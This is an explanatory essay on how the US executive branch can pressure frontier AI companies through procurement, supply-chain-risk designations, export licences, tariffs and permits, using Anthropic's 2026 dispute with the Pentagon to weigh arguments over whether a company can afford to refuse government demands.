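# Federal leverage over frontier AI companies and the cost of refusing the government

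## What AI companies need from the president

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. American examples are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta. Agencies in the US executive branch buy these companies' models, decide which technology may leave the country, issue some of the permits for data centers and review planned acquisitions. A president can therefore influence a company by granting or withholding something it needs. Leverage here means that ability, as distinct from ordering a company by law to act. A refusal is a company's decision to reject a government demand about how its models may be used, and to maintain that decision under pressure.

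After months of negotiation, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to give the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense) an "all lawful uses" clause, which would have let the government use its models for anything the law allows. The company did so because it would not lift its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, President Trump said in February 2026 that he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier's products endanger government systems. Hegseth made the designation under two laws. A federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation in August, but an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes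 to one on 25 September, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The court had not answered by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought it would probably agree.

### What a frontier company runs on

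Training and running these models takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, in data centers that use a great deal of electricity. Anthropic described this dependence in unusual detail in the prospectus it published in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had committed between $542 billion and $567 billion to future "compute" (computing capacity) and infrastructure. Of that, $417 billion falls under agreements that begin in 2026 or 2027 and last one to 20 years. The rest pays for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031.

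Most of the capacity belongs to other companies. Anthropic's three main cloud suppliers are Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and it has also signed contracts with SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029. The three cloud suppliers compete with Anthropic, own stakes in it and buy its models, so the company has reason to want alternatives. One is a programme called Anthropic Direct, under which partners find the land, power and buildings for new data centers and Anthropic leases the compute. Rent under those leases comes to $125.2 billion over five years. (The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts total compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. The gap between that figure and Forlini's is about the size of the SpaceX contracts and the new leases together, so Mowshowitz may simply have added them.)

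These promises are large next to the company's sales. Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion of it on compute; Mowshowitz gives third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion. At the third-quarter pace, even Forlini's lower figure for the commitments equals about eight years of revenue. The payments are spread over many years, but the plan clearly assumes that sales keep growing, so the company can't do without customers for long. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors the fight with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that customers might delay purchases, drop them or ask for extra contractual protection. Because a prospectus is supposed to list everything that might go wrong, the warning shows that the company saw a plausible risk, but not how many customers left.

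Capital has been easier to find. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by late October and still had $131 billion of it, by Mowshowitz's account. Its share sale in November raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Oreskovic's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (2026). One of the two supply-chain-risk designations was still in force at the time. The president doesn't license private investment and can affect it only by changing what investors expect. Anthropic did warn investors in its prospectus that its position on AI safety might bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (2026).

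Electricity and sites may be harder to secure than money. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Harrison Rolfes names compute and energy as Anthropic's biggest hurdles. Rolfes doesn't count regulation as a hurdle because it only sets policies a company has to follow. That view is reasonable for rules that apply to everyone, but less so where an official has discretion over one company's permit or licence, which gives the government leverage over that company.

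Frontier companies also hire researchers from abroad, who need the federal government's permission to work in the United States.

### The powers that bear on these needs

Federal agencies can make the purchase of AI models conditional on terms such as the "all lawful uses" clause. Supply-chain exclusion has broader effects than losing a contract. Under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, the defense secretary can exclude a risky source from procurement for national security systems. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 was the second legal basis for excluding Anthropic.

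An export licence is Commerce Department permission to send a controlled item or technology abroad or to a foreign person. The department can require one named company to get a licence for a specified transaction by sending it an "is-informed" letter. Such permission can be worth a great deal. *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2026) describes an agreement that allows tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced American chips to go to Qatar.

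Data centers and the power plants that supply them need permits, some of them federal, and the government can also offer federal land to build on. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission enforce the antitrust laws that govern how large technology companies compete. One of the two agencies also reviews a planned acquisition before it may close.

The government could also make it harder for a company to hire and keep foreign researchers by refusing or delaying their work visas. A licence requirement on technology can affect the same researchers, since it can cover transfers to a foreign person as well as shipments abroad.

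Tariff exemptions matter because so much of the hardware comes from other countries. In January 2026 a White House proclamation put a 25% duty on certain advanced chips, on national-security grounds, but did not apply it to chips for use in US data centers. Computer processing units worth $143.2 billion entered the country in the first half of the year largely untaxed because of that exemption, as Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, reports. If the full rate had applied to all of them, importers would have owed about $36 billion for six months. (This is an upper bound, since the duty covers only a narrow band of chips.)

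The exemption has looked insecure since the summer. *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026), by CCIA, a technology-industry association that wants to keep and widen the exemption, describes it as still under review in October. CCIA estimates that a 25% tariff on semiconductors and servers would act as a 15.6% tax on building data centers and put about $900 billion of planned investment at risk between 2027 and 2031. Because CCIA is campaigning against the tariff, it has a strong incentive to choose assumptions that make the tariff look expensive. Its estimate of the annual cost doubled from $90 billion in June to $180 billion in October, partly because it assumed a larger construction boom. Even a fraction of that cost would matter to companies with commitments like Anthropic's.

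So far this power has applied to a whole industry. When the US Trade Representative drew up separate tariffs against foreign overcapacity in November, the office left out semiconductors and IT equipment (안 2026, *반도체·車, '과잉생산' 지목됐지만 이번 관세선 빠져*). But according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has described a broad chip tariff that would exempt companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States. If officials decide which commitments count, they could favour one company over another.

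### Declining to buy, punishing and compelling

A government that dislikes a company's refusal can do three different things about it.

It can decline to buy. The company then loses the government's own purchases and nothing else, as it would with any dissatisfied customer.

The government can do more than decline to buy from a company. It can also punish the company by restricting its dealings with others or a permission unrelated to the purchase. The clearest case from 2026 is Hegseth's order barring military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Read literally, such an order covers any cloud or chip supplier that also sells to the military, and Anthropic cannot train models or serve customers without such suppliers.

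The government can also compel a company through a statute, or an order authorised by one, making compliance a legal duty. Nationalization, which Nolan lists among the political risks in Anthropic's prospectus, would be an extreme form of this.

Declining to buy from a company and punishing it are forms of leverage, but compelling it is not. Under the first two, the company can still legally refuse, though the losses it would face might change its mind. It therefore makes sense to ask how large those losses would be and whether the company could absorb them. Under compulsion, the company must obey, persuade a court to set the order aside, or break the law. Wealth may pay for better lawyers, but it doesn't change the company's legal duty.

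Whether a government demand is compulsion or leverage depends on whether the law requires what the government is asking for, so a binding legal power can still serve as leverage. An export control, for example, is binding law, and a company that ships without a required licence breaks it. But if officials withhold a licence until the company accepts an "all lawful uses" clause, the company may still refuse and go without the licence, because no law requires it to sign.

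The line between declining to buy from a company and punishing it is less clear. Trump's instruction was only a refusal to buy, though it applied to every federal agency at once. The supply-chain-risk designation falls in between. It excludes the company from certain procurement, but private customers also learn from it that the government considers the products dangerous. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

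Sorting an action into one of these categories also does not settle whether it was lawful. Rita Lin, the San Francisco judge, blocked both the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, and called the designation before her court "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). According to Defense News, the appeals court majority found the designation under the other law reasonable and rejected the claim that the Pentagon had retaliated.

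### Six questions about each power

How much pressure a given power puts on a company that refuses depends on the answers to six questions:

- How much does it cost the company? The loss of government sales is usually the easy part to count. Lost private customers, delayed construction and more expensive hardware can cost more, and they are harder to attribute to the government's action. The size of the company matters too, since a loss of $2 billion means something different to a business with $16.8 billion in quarterly revenue than to a start-up.
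- How fast does it act? In June 2026 officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down two models, in an episode involving export controls that Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* describes. By contrast, the review of the data-center tariff exemption has lasted months, which gives companies time to lobby, sue or stock up on hardware.
- Who decides? A president or cabinet secretary who can act alone can carry out a threat more easily than one who needs the agreement of several agencies. The answer also tells the company whom it has to persuade.
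- Can the government aim it at one company? A supply-chain-risk designation names its target, and so does an is-informed letter. The January chip duty applies to a class of goods, whoever imports them.
- Can a court review it? Judges did examine Hegseth's designations, and reached opposite results under two laws. Timing matters as well: Lin's decision striking down one designation came about five months after the Pentagon acted, and a company may lose customers in the meantime that no judgment brings back.
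- What does it cost the government? Excluding a supplier means giving up its product, which is a small sacrifice if a rival's model does the job and a serious one if it doesn't. Some powers also harm bystanders. Ending the tariff exemption in order to hurt one AI company would raise costs for every other company that builds data centers, including those that had accepted the government's terms.

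## The case that no AI company can keep refusing

A frontier company might withstand any one of these powers. Pessimists about refusal think it can't withstand all of them for long, because a president who fails with one can try another. Pessimists who think the government treated Anthropic disgracefully make much the same prediction as those who think a private company has no business setting conditions for the military.

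### Pressure from outside the contract

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave the sympathetic version of this case in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (March 2026). Patel admired Anthropic's refusal and would not have objected if the Pentagon had simply taken its business elsewhere. But he was alarmed by how many other ways a president can put pressure on a company that resists, including through permits for new power plants and antitrust enforcement. The government also has contracts with the large technology companies that Anthropic relies on for chips and funding, and officials could quietly make those contracts conditional on the companies no longer dealing with Anthropic.

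Patel thought the government would keep its leverage even if it backed down on the supply-chain-risk designation. Prediction markets at the time put the chance of it backing down at 81%.

Patel expected Anthropic to survive the designation, but thought the same measure would do more damage as AI spread. A contractor can keep Claude out of its Pentagon work while Claude is optional, but this gets difficult once Claude has written the code that the contractor's products run on. But Patel suspected that most technology companies would rather give up a Pentagon contract worth a tiny share of their revenue than their AI supplier. As AI spreads, both the government and AI companies therefore have more to lose, and it isn't obvious which of them will benefit.

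Patel also doubted that refusal would achieve much even if the company survived, because many developers would match today's best models within about a year and some vendor would agree to help with mass surveillance. A company could hold out indefinitely and still not prevent the use it objects to, since the government would get a model from another vendor.

### A private rival to the state

Technology analyst Ben Thompson reaches a starker conclusion in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* (2026). He starts from the premise that law matters only as far as someone can enforce it. Nobody can enforce international law against a strong state, he argues, so in practice the strong state decides what is legal. He then takes up a comparison that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made between selling advanced chips to China and selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

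If a private company had built nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military, Thompson writes, the United States "would absolutely be incentivized to destroy that company". If AI really is that powerful, Thompson argues, a company developing it is building a power base that might one day rival the military, and the government won't tolerate its insisting on independence. The company can accept a "subservient position" and leave decisions about use to Congress and the president. Otherwise the government will destroy it or remove its chief executive.

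The government's power over AI companies comes from its ability to use armed force and has little to do with what it buys. In The a16z Show's interview *Ben Thompson* (2026), Thompson recalled that Intel co-founder Bob Noyce would sell chips to the government but wouldn't design them for it, because the consumer and business market was so much larger. AI costs far more to develop than chips did then, and companies can cover that cost only by selling to everyone, so the government is a small customer for them too.

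Many readers took this as approval. One reading, on the blog Birchtree, was that Thompson was telling Anthropic to allow anything the government wanted. Thompson replied in the interview that the essay was "not a normative article", regretted omitting that caveat, and said "intolerable" had meant intolerable to those with power. Thompson did not endorse the designation, describing it as meant to hurt Anthropic. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), rejected this defence, arguing that almost nobody had read the essay that way and that Thompson must have known they wouldn't.

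Thompson seems to be describing the punishment while approving of the outcome it is meant to secure. The Stratechery essay includes a plain statement that Thompson doesn't want Anthropic destroyed, and it calls Hegseth's order to contractors an extreme measure. But Thompson also says there that elected officials should hold this power and that Amodei's judgment on security isn't to be trusted. (The route Thompson preferred in the interview was for Anthropic to sell to the government and for Congress to pass a law on digital surveillance.)

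Others did endorse the conclusion. Noah Smith's Noahpinion post *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* (2026) argues that a state can't function without a monopoly on the use of force. Smith thinks AI companies can either try to overthrow the state or submit to it, and recommends submitting. *AI's Oppenheimer Moment* (Torenberg, 2026) imagines a private bomb-maker that offers President Truman atomic weapons in 1945, but with a kill switch that disarms them near population centers.

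Patel rejects the nuclear comparison. A bomb does one thing, whereas AI is closer to industrialization, and free societies didn't respond to industrialization by letting the government requisition any factory it liked. Several companies also make frontier models, so a government that wants one can sign a contract with a willing supplier. (If only one company could build such systems, Patel would agree that it shouldn't stay in private hands.)

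Competitors pose a real problem for Thompson's argument. If none of them can replace Anthropic's models, the government would lose what it wants by destroying the company, and officials would do better to seize control of it, which would be compulsion rather than leverage. The government loses little by punishing Anthropic if competitors can replace its models, but then Anthropic isn't much of a rival to the state.

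Thompson also doesn't say when his prediction will come true. After the government's order led Anthropic to switch off two models in June 2026, he wrote in Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* that it didn't matter whether these models were powerful enough to justify the order, since the next one would be, or the one after that. He may be right, but a company deciding whether to refuse this year needs to know whether the government will treat it as a rival this year, and it can't tell that from his argument.

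### From dependence to giving in

The more practical argument that no AI company can keep refusing the government is that these companies depend on chips, electricity and other essentials, and a shortage of any one can hold up everything else. This argument doesn't require AI to resemble a nuclear weapon.

Leaving the country wouldn't free a company from federal pressure, so threatening to leave would give it little leverage in a negotiation. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* explains that moving chips abroad counts as an export, which the president can restrict. Emergency economic powers would also let the president block the foreign transactions that a move requires. Neither step needs a vote in Congress. A company could abandon its American assets and start again elsewhere, but it would need a new chip supply chain, and any foreign bank that wanted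 to keep doing business in the United States would have to turn it away.

When a power rests on a broad phrase such as "national security", an official has wide discretion to use it against one company without having to prove much beforehand. Unspoken conditions are even harder to contest. A cloud company that loses a federal contract, for example, might never learn whether its dealings with Anthropic were the reason.

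A company can suffer losses before a court decides its case. Mowshowitz was sure that Hegseth's original order to contractors had no legal basis and would fail in court. But he thought enforcement alone could have caused major disruption if Anthropic had failed to get a temporary restraining order, an emergency court order that halts an action while the case proceeds.

Customers and investors may pull back from an AI company without any government order. In Hyperdimensional's *Clawed* (2026), Dean Ball, who worked in the Trump administration in 2025 but opposed the designation, gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer. The government had never labelled DeepSeek a supply-chain risk, yet by Ball's account no organisation with meaningful government business would use its models, because the regulatory risk was too high. Ball expected the action against Anthropic to extend that risk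 to American AI and raise the cost of capital for the whole industry. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Ball added that any start-up hoping to sell to the Pentagon would now have to avoid Claude pre-emptively.

Compliance in anticipation of punishment occurs when people do what they expect an official to want, before any order, because they fear what will happen if they don't. It takes almost no effort from the government. Courts have very little to review, since a customer who quietly picks another supplier hasn't obeyed any order. It is also hard to measure, because companies don't announce the contracts they decided not to sign.

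A company finds it harder to refuse the government's terms when a rival accepts them. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. *A Piece on the Board* (Jordamøn, 2026) concluded that the government's ability to switch suppliers mattered more than which company supplied the model. Being useful to the military had not given Anthropic power over it. Mowshowitz thought the government would probably not have issued the designation if OpenAI had held out with Anthropic.

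Other companies then learn not to refuse. Ball summed up the message to every investor and corporation as "do business on our terms, or we will end your business". Before the designation, Posner (2026) wrote that Hegseth was trying to make an example of Anthropic, and urged other businesses to resist. *An Open Letter to the Department of War and Congress* warned that technology companies would learn to accept the government's terms or expect retaliation.

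The Miami Herald opinion article *From oversight to coercion* suggests that Trump's 2025 executive order on "woke AI" had already put the industry on notice. After the June shutdown, the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge predicted that AI companies would put the government's demands ahead of their users' interests, because annoyed users are a smaller threat than an official who can shut the company down. If that's right, companies will usually comply where they might have refused, and nobody will see the pressure that led them to do so.

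### Which steps the conclusion needs

Three of these steps are necessary. The company must depend on things that officials can take away, officials must have enough discretion to do so, and the losses must come faster than courts can stop them. If judges reliably suspended punishments within days, even an order that threatened the company's existence would do limited harm.

Whether the argument also needs cautious customers depends on the size of the direct loss. A company that lost its chips and cloud computing would fail however loyal its customers were. The designation that the Pentagon formally issued in March was much narrower than Hegseth's first announcement, and Mowshowitz put the direct loss of business at practically nothing. With a direct loss that small, nearly all the damage has to come from customers' caution and from fear of further measures. Mowshowitz expected little from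 either, because most of the largest companies already used Claude and had good reason to keep it. (Anthropic has since claimed billions of dollars in lost business.)

Ball took the indirect damage more seriously, but Ball's reasoning is awkward for the pessimists. If customers conclude that the government might act against any American AI company, they have less reason to leave Anthropic for an American rival. A higher cost of capital across the industry would also affect companies that had accepted the government's terms, so it wouldn't specifically penalize refusal.

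Refusing the government can harm a company even if no rival complies. A compliant rival mainly helps the government keep up the punishment for longer, because the government still has a frontier model to use. Other companies learn from the punishment only after it happens, so the lesson they draw can't explain why the first company would give in. But that lesson does affect whether any AI company can keep refusing, because a company that refuses alone is easier to replace than several that refuse together.

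The pessimists also tend to leave out what a company can lose by accepting. A company has a financial reason to give in only if refusing would cost it more than accepting. Thompson observed that OpenAI's agreement put it at odds with the people it needs to hire in San Francisco, though in line with the broader public. Accepting also doesn't bring lasting safety if officials are as unconstrained as the pessimists believe. Their wide discretion makes their threats more frightening, but it also makes their promises less valuable, because an official who can punish any refusal at will can come back next year with a larger demand. A company short of money might still accept to get through the year.

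The argument shows only that refusing the government can badly hurt a company, though some who make it claim that no company can keep refusing. Siegler wrote in *When Knees Buckle, then Bend, then Break* that Amodei "had no choice" and was mistaken to think he had one. Yet Anthropic was still fighting the designation in court in October, seven months after the Pentagon issued it.

Federal leverage would make refusal impossible only if the losses put the company out of business before it could get relief. Hegseth's original order might have done that to Anthropic if officials had enforced it literally and cut the company off from its cloud suppliers. Thompson and Ball both thought the order exceeded Hegseth's legal authority.

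The government could also end a refusal by taking the company over. Alex Karp, chief executive of the military software supplier Palantir, warned in March that Silicon Valley would bring nationalization on itself if it took away white-collar jobs and also let the military down (Fortune, 2026). But nationalizing a company would be far harder for a president than withholding a permit. Redwood Research notes that a president can't seize private property without the consent of Congress, and that the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilization, no longer allows it because the relevant parts have expired.

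The pessimists' argument about time is more convincing. A company that keeps growing needs new permits, licences and computing capacity every year, and each application gives officials another chance to apply pressure. The company has to hold out every time, because giving way once may be all the government needs. This pressure can work without any single loss being fatal, but only if officials stay interested for years and their successors want the same thing.

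## The case that refusal can be afforded

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks Thompson may be right about how powerful states behave but wrong about what a company should conclude from it. He has argued for years that governments should oversee frontier AI more closely, so he has no general objection to state power over these companies. His reply to Thompson, *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?* (Wiblin, 2026), appeared in late March, before any court had ruled on the designation.

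### Wiblin's reply to Thompson

Wiblin objects that Thompson's essay starts as a prediction and turns into advice. Anyone might have foreseen that the government would punish Anthropic, but people easily go from finding something predictable to finding it acceptable. Wiblin thinks this is dangerous when the act is harmful or unlawful and the people doing it are powerful.

That only partly answers the charge of naivety, since a company can be in the right and still run out of money. Wiblin also gives reasons to think resistance might work. He estimates that about 90% of the tech industry opposed using the designation this way. OpenAI and Microsoft, which compete with Anthropic, backed its case, as did conservative technology experts who mostly agree with the administration about AI. Legal analysts gave Anthropic a good chance of winning, and Wiblin thinks a win would set a precedent protecting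 the whole industry from economic coercion.

The courts have so far given Wiblin about half of what he hoped for, because Anthropic defeated only one of the two designations. The September ruling set a precedent in the government's favour, and the next company to refuse will have to argue against it unless the full appeals court reverses it.

Wiblin answers the claim that the state would inevitably destroy such a company by looking at what officials did. If they had come to see AI companies as builders of private nuclear weapons, he would expect them to deal with the whole industry, since OpenAI and xAI wouldn't become safe just by offering looser contract terms. He would also expect officials to want rules against careless development and leaks to China, propose legislation, and try not to alienate AI researchers. He saw none of this, and officials were instead punishing one company for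 rejecting the terms of a contract.

This is a good reason to doubt that Thompson's theory explains the events of 2026, but it isn't very reassuring. A government worried about a rival power would act only once an AI company had become extraordinarily strong, while one that punishes companies over contract terms might act at any time. Still, officials fighting over a contract have less reason to continue once the fight starts to hurt them. Much of the case that companies can bear the consequences of refusing is about how much the fight could hurt those officials.

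### What the company keeps and what the government risks

The Pentagon was a small customer for Anthropic. Shortly before the designation, the newsletter Understanding AI compared the company's $200 million defense contract with its projected 2026 revenue of $18 billion, about ninety times as much, and concluded that Anthropic could easily walk away. Anthropic has since grown quickly, taking in roughly $200 million a day in the third quarter. Its private sales are also spread across many customers. According to a Financial Times report that Willison summarises on his weblog, Anthropic told investors that about 6,000 customers each spend at least $100,000 a year.

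Anthropic kept gaining private customers after its break with the Pentagon. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* reports that 19.5% of the businesses using Ramp, an expense-management company, paid for Anthropic's models in January. By April the share was 34.4%, ahead of OpenAI's 32.3%, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). This growth makes it hard to argue that the government's hostility scared off ordinary companies, though the figures count businesses rather than dollars, and Ramp's customers may not include many of the large defense contractors most exposed to the designation.

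The government also stood to lose access to a model it valued. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that insiders said in March that Claude was far better for warfare than any other model, and that ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok might need months to come close. The same insiders thought a lasting blacklisting would cost Anthropic tens of billions of dollars in direct and indirect contracts over the coming years. If both estimates were right, each side had a reason to settle. Seizing control might not have got the government what it wanted either. Understanding AI points out that officials might be able to force Anthropic to train a new model for the military, but couldn't force it to train a good one, because the company would be unlikely to put its best researchers on the project.

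Punishing a leading supplier also hurts companies that had no part in the dispute. Figma, which makes design software, used Claude to build the AI features in the products it sells to federal agencies. In May it warned investors that the designation might harm its ability to sell to the government if it couldn't find a suitable replacement for Claude, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026). Companies in this position have a reason to lobby against the punishment. But the warning also suggests that they might switch to another model, which would spare the government some of the harm and leave Anthropic with more of it.

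A rich company can also pay for a long court fight. A March commentary in Fortune (2026) predicted that the designation would fail in court, and noted that Anthropic had billions of dollars and could hire the best lawyers. A start-up with the same legal arguments might run out of money before a judge heard them.

### Whether punishment makes other suppliers wary

Optimists about refusal expect each public punishment of a company to make others more reluctant to sell to the government. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) reports that Pentagon officials believed Amodei's public statement was partly aimed at sympathetic engineers at rival companies, and feared it would harm the department's future dealings with the industry. OpenAI faced a backlash for stepping in. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) recounts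 that its chief executive, Sam Altman, soon wanted to amend the agreement and admitted that it looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

But the Pentagon still found suppliers. In May it announced agreements with eight technology companies for AI on its classified networks, according to Live in the Future's *Anthropic Was the Only AI on the Pentagon's Classified Networks*. Those companies may well have been alarmed by Anthropic's treatment, but in the short run it is safer for an alarmed company to sign whatever the government offers than to stay away. The fear that Wiblin hoped would unite the industry can therefore lead companies to comply, as the pessimists predict.

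An analyst interviewed in June by Fortune (2026) thought that month's shutdown of two Anthropic models might make OpenAI hesitate before releasing its next one, for fear of losing billions to a similar order. Foreign customers might also look for suppliers in their own countries. Both effects would hurt American AI companies in general and give the government a reason for restraint, but only if officials care more about the industry's health than about winning the dispute.

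### Waiting for a change of government

A company with enough cash could try to wait out Trump's term, which ends in January 2029, a little under three years after he told agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The opposing party might win control of Congress sooner, and it could then hold hearings and use the Pentagon's budget to bargain with him. Repealing one of the president's powers is harder, because it takes the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

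Public opinion may help the company in the meantime. Wiblin cites a YouGov/Economist poll that asked Americans whether AI companies should be able to limit what the military does with their products. Respondents favoured such limits over leaving the choice to the military by almost two to one. It's unclear how many people would vote on that basis.

The next president will inherit the same powers, along with any court rulings that upheld this president's use of them. Waiting for a new administration works best if the dispute is specific to the current officials. If Thompson is right that any government would eventually want control, a new president would only pause the dispute.

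### Companies that outgrow the state

The argument so far assumes the balance of power as it stood in 2026, but some people expect it to shift towards the companies. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, asks whether governments will still be able to restrain AI development if they later decide they must. He describes fifteen developments that could prevent them from doing so.

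One of the fifteen is the influence of AI companies, which Barnett expects to gain political and economic power. Their leaders tend to believe in the benefits of advanced AI and stand to gain enormously from building it, so he expects them to lobby against restraint. They may also use their own models to sway the public. He cites a case in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site to discredit critics. Another development is society's growing dependence on AI. As the economy, the military and daily life rely more on these systems, the downsides of restricting them become more visible, and investors commit large sums on the assumption that progress will continue.

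The same changes would help a company that refuses a government demand, because a punishment that interrupted its service would hurt more voters and more agencies. But Barnett sees these changes as a danger, because a company that can ignore pressure to permit mass surveillance may also be able to ignore a justified demand, such as one to stop training a model that could cause a catastrophe.

Barnett's analysis is also less reassuring for these companies than his forecast. He thinks their influence is reversible, though society's dependence would be hard to undo. Most AI computing power is still in a fairly small number of large data centers, which makes it easy for a government to find, and Barnett wants to keep it that way. A growing company also needs more and more chips and electricity, so its exposure to federal power increases along with its influence.

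Lobbying against a law also differs from surviving a targeted punishment. AI companies may all have reason to oppose a general limit on training, so they can fight it together. But when the government punishes one company, its competitors can gain customers by staying quiet.

### Which companies could afford to refuse

Most of the evidence that a company can withstand the consequences of refusing the government comes from Anthropic, which entered the dispute with a leading product and enormous private demand. Its lead may not last. In *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*, Kharazian, the economist who compiles Ramp's figures, warned that OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, did the same tasks more cheaply and that switching between the two cost almost nothing. According to the report that Willison summarises, by the summer OpenAI's annualised revenue had risen 35% in part of a quarter, after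 it released GPT 5.6. Low switching costs helped Anthropic gain customers quickly in the spring, and they would let those customers leave just as quickly. If the best model is only months ahead of its rivals, a government willing to fight for years can wait for one of them to catch up.

Anthropic's managers are unusually well protected from impatient shareholders. A company organised by the founders gets 50.1% of the vote on most matters put to shareholders, and an independent trust elects the majority of the board (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh its stated public purpose against profit. Outside investors therefore can't remove Amodei for turning down a government contract, but they can sell their shares or decline to buy new ones. Anthropic has plenty of cash for now, but investors' decisions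 still matter because of its losses, which *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) highlights in its summary of the filing.

Suppliers matter at least as much. Rolfes told Morningstar that Anthropic has more room for error than a smaller AI company because it has spread its computing across several suppliers. He added that contracted capacity doesn't necessarily have power and permits, so this protection is limited. A smaller company that depended on one cloud provider would have much less protection if that provider came under pressure.

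A start-up that sells mainly to the military almost certainly couldn't afford a long refusal. A giant like Google is harder to judge, because it could absorb the loss of a contract far more easily than Anthropic could, but its cloud business, as Stratechery notes, also has Pentagon contracts, so officials could withhold more. The company best placed to refuse may be one that sells a product customers can't easily replace, does little other business with the government and can choose among several suppliers. Anthropic came close to fitting that description in early 2026, but few other companies come close.

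### Surviving one punishment and surviving several

Anthropic's survival so far is little evidence that it could have survived the order to contractors that Hegseth first announced, because it has faced only the narrower designation. Mowshowitz thought the order as written would have been "corporate murder". The March commentary in Fortune likewise warned that Anthropic might not remain viable in the United States if every federal supplier had to prove it had no exposure to the company's products.

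Punishments can also make each other worse. A company can afford to lose federal contracts because private customers keep paying, but it loses that protection if a second measure reaches private sales. In June the Commerce Department restricted exports of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to ensure it complied. The department later lifted the restrictions. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors something similar could happen again.

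It isn't certain that the June order was punishment for the earlier refusal. The law firm Mishcon de Reya argued that the order had to be read in light of the months of conflict before it. A Lawfare column put much of the blame on Anthropic for repeatedly antagonising the White House. Whatever the motive, a company under pressure from two departments has to plan for both.

By a rough estimate, if Anthropic lost half its revenue for a year at the third-quarter rate, it would lose about $34 billion, or roughly a quarter of the $131 billion it held in October. It could probably survive that if investors and suppliers stayed loyal. But if investors became nervous, Anthropic would also have to use more of that cash for its large computing commitments. Cash would also be little help if the government withheld a permit or licence.

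Each added punishment also makes things harder for the government. It may need another department's cooperation, it harms more bystanders, and a series of actions against one company may look more like retaliation to a judge. These obstacles matter in a campaign that lasts for years. They would do less to stop two or three measures imposed within a few weeks, which is when a company would find out whether it could withstand the consequences of continuing to refuse. Anthropic didn't face that test in June, because it obeyed the Commerce Department's order while saying it disagreed.

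## The case that the government may withhold its business

Both sides of the debate over whether an AI company can afford to refuse the government count lost government sales as part of the cost. The Pentagon's defenders see much of that loss as the ordinary result of a customer disliking a supplier's terms and buying elsewhere. If they're right, the government does not wrong a company by withholding business over its terms, even if the company suffers badly.

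### Who decides what the military may do

The Pentagon's reasoning comes mostly from Emil Michael, the undersecretary of defense who pressed Anthropic to change its contract. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to 'cross the Rubicon' on military AI*, Michael says the country already makes rules on surveillance through bills that Congress writes and the president signs, and through agency regulations. He says the Pentagon would obey those rules, but that letting one company add its own is "not democratic". An opinion article in The Washington Times (2026) adds that elected leaders, unlike contractors, answer to voters for the use of force.

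Michael also had a practical objection. When he raised situations that Anthropic's limits might rule out, such as defending against a drone swarm, the company offered him exceptions one at a time. SecurityWeek reports that he replied that he couldn't predict everything the military might use AI for over the next 20 years. By his account in Pirate Wires, Anthropic would have used its own judgment to decide on anything outside its terms. He wanted a single clause covering every lawful use instead.

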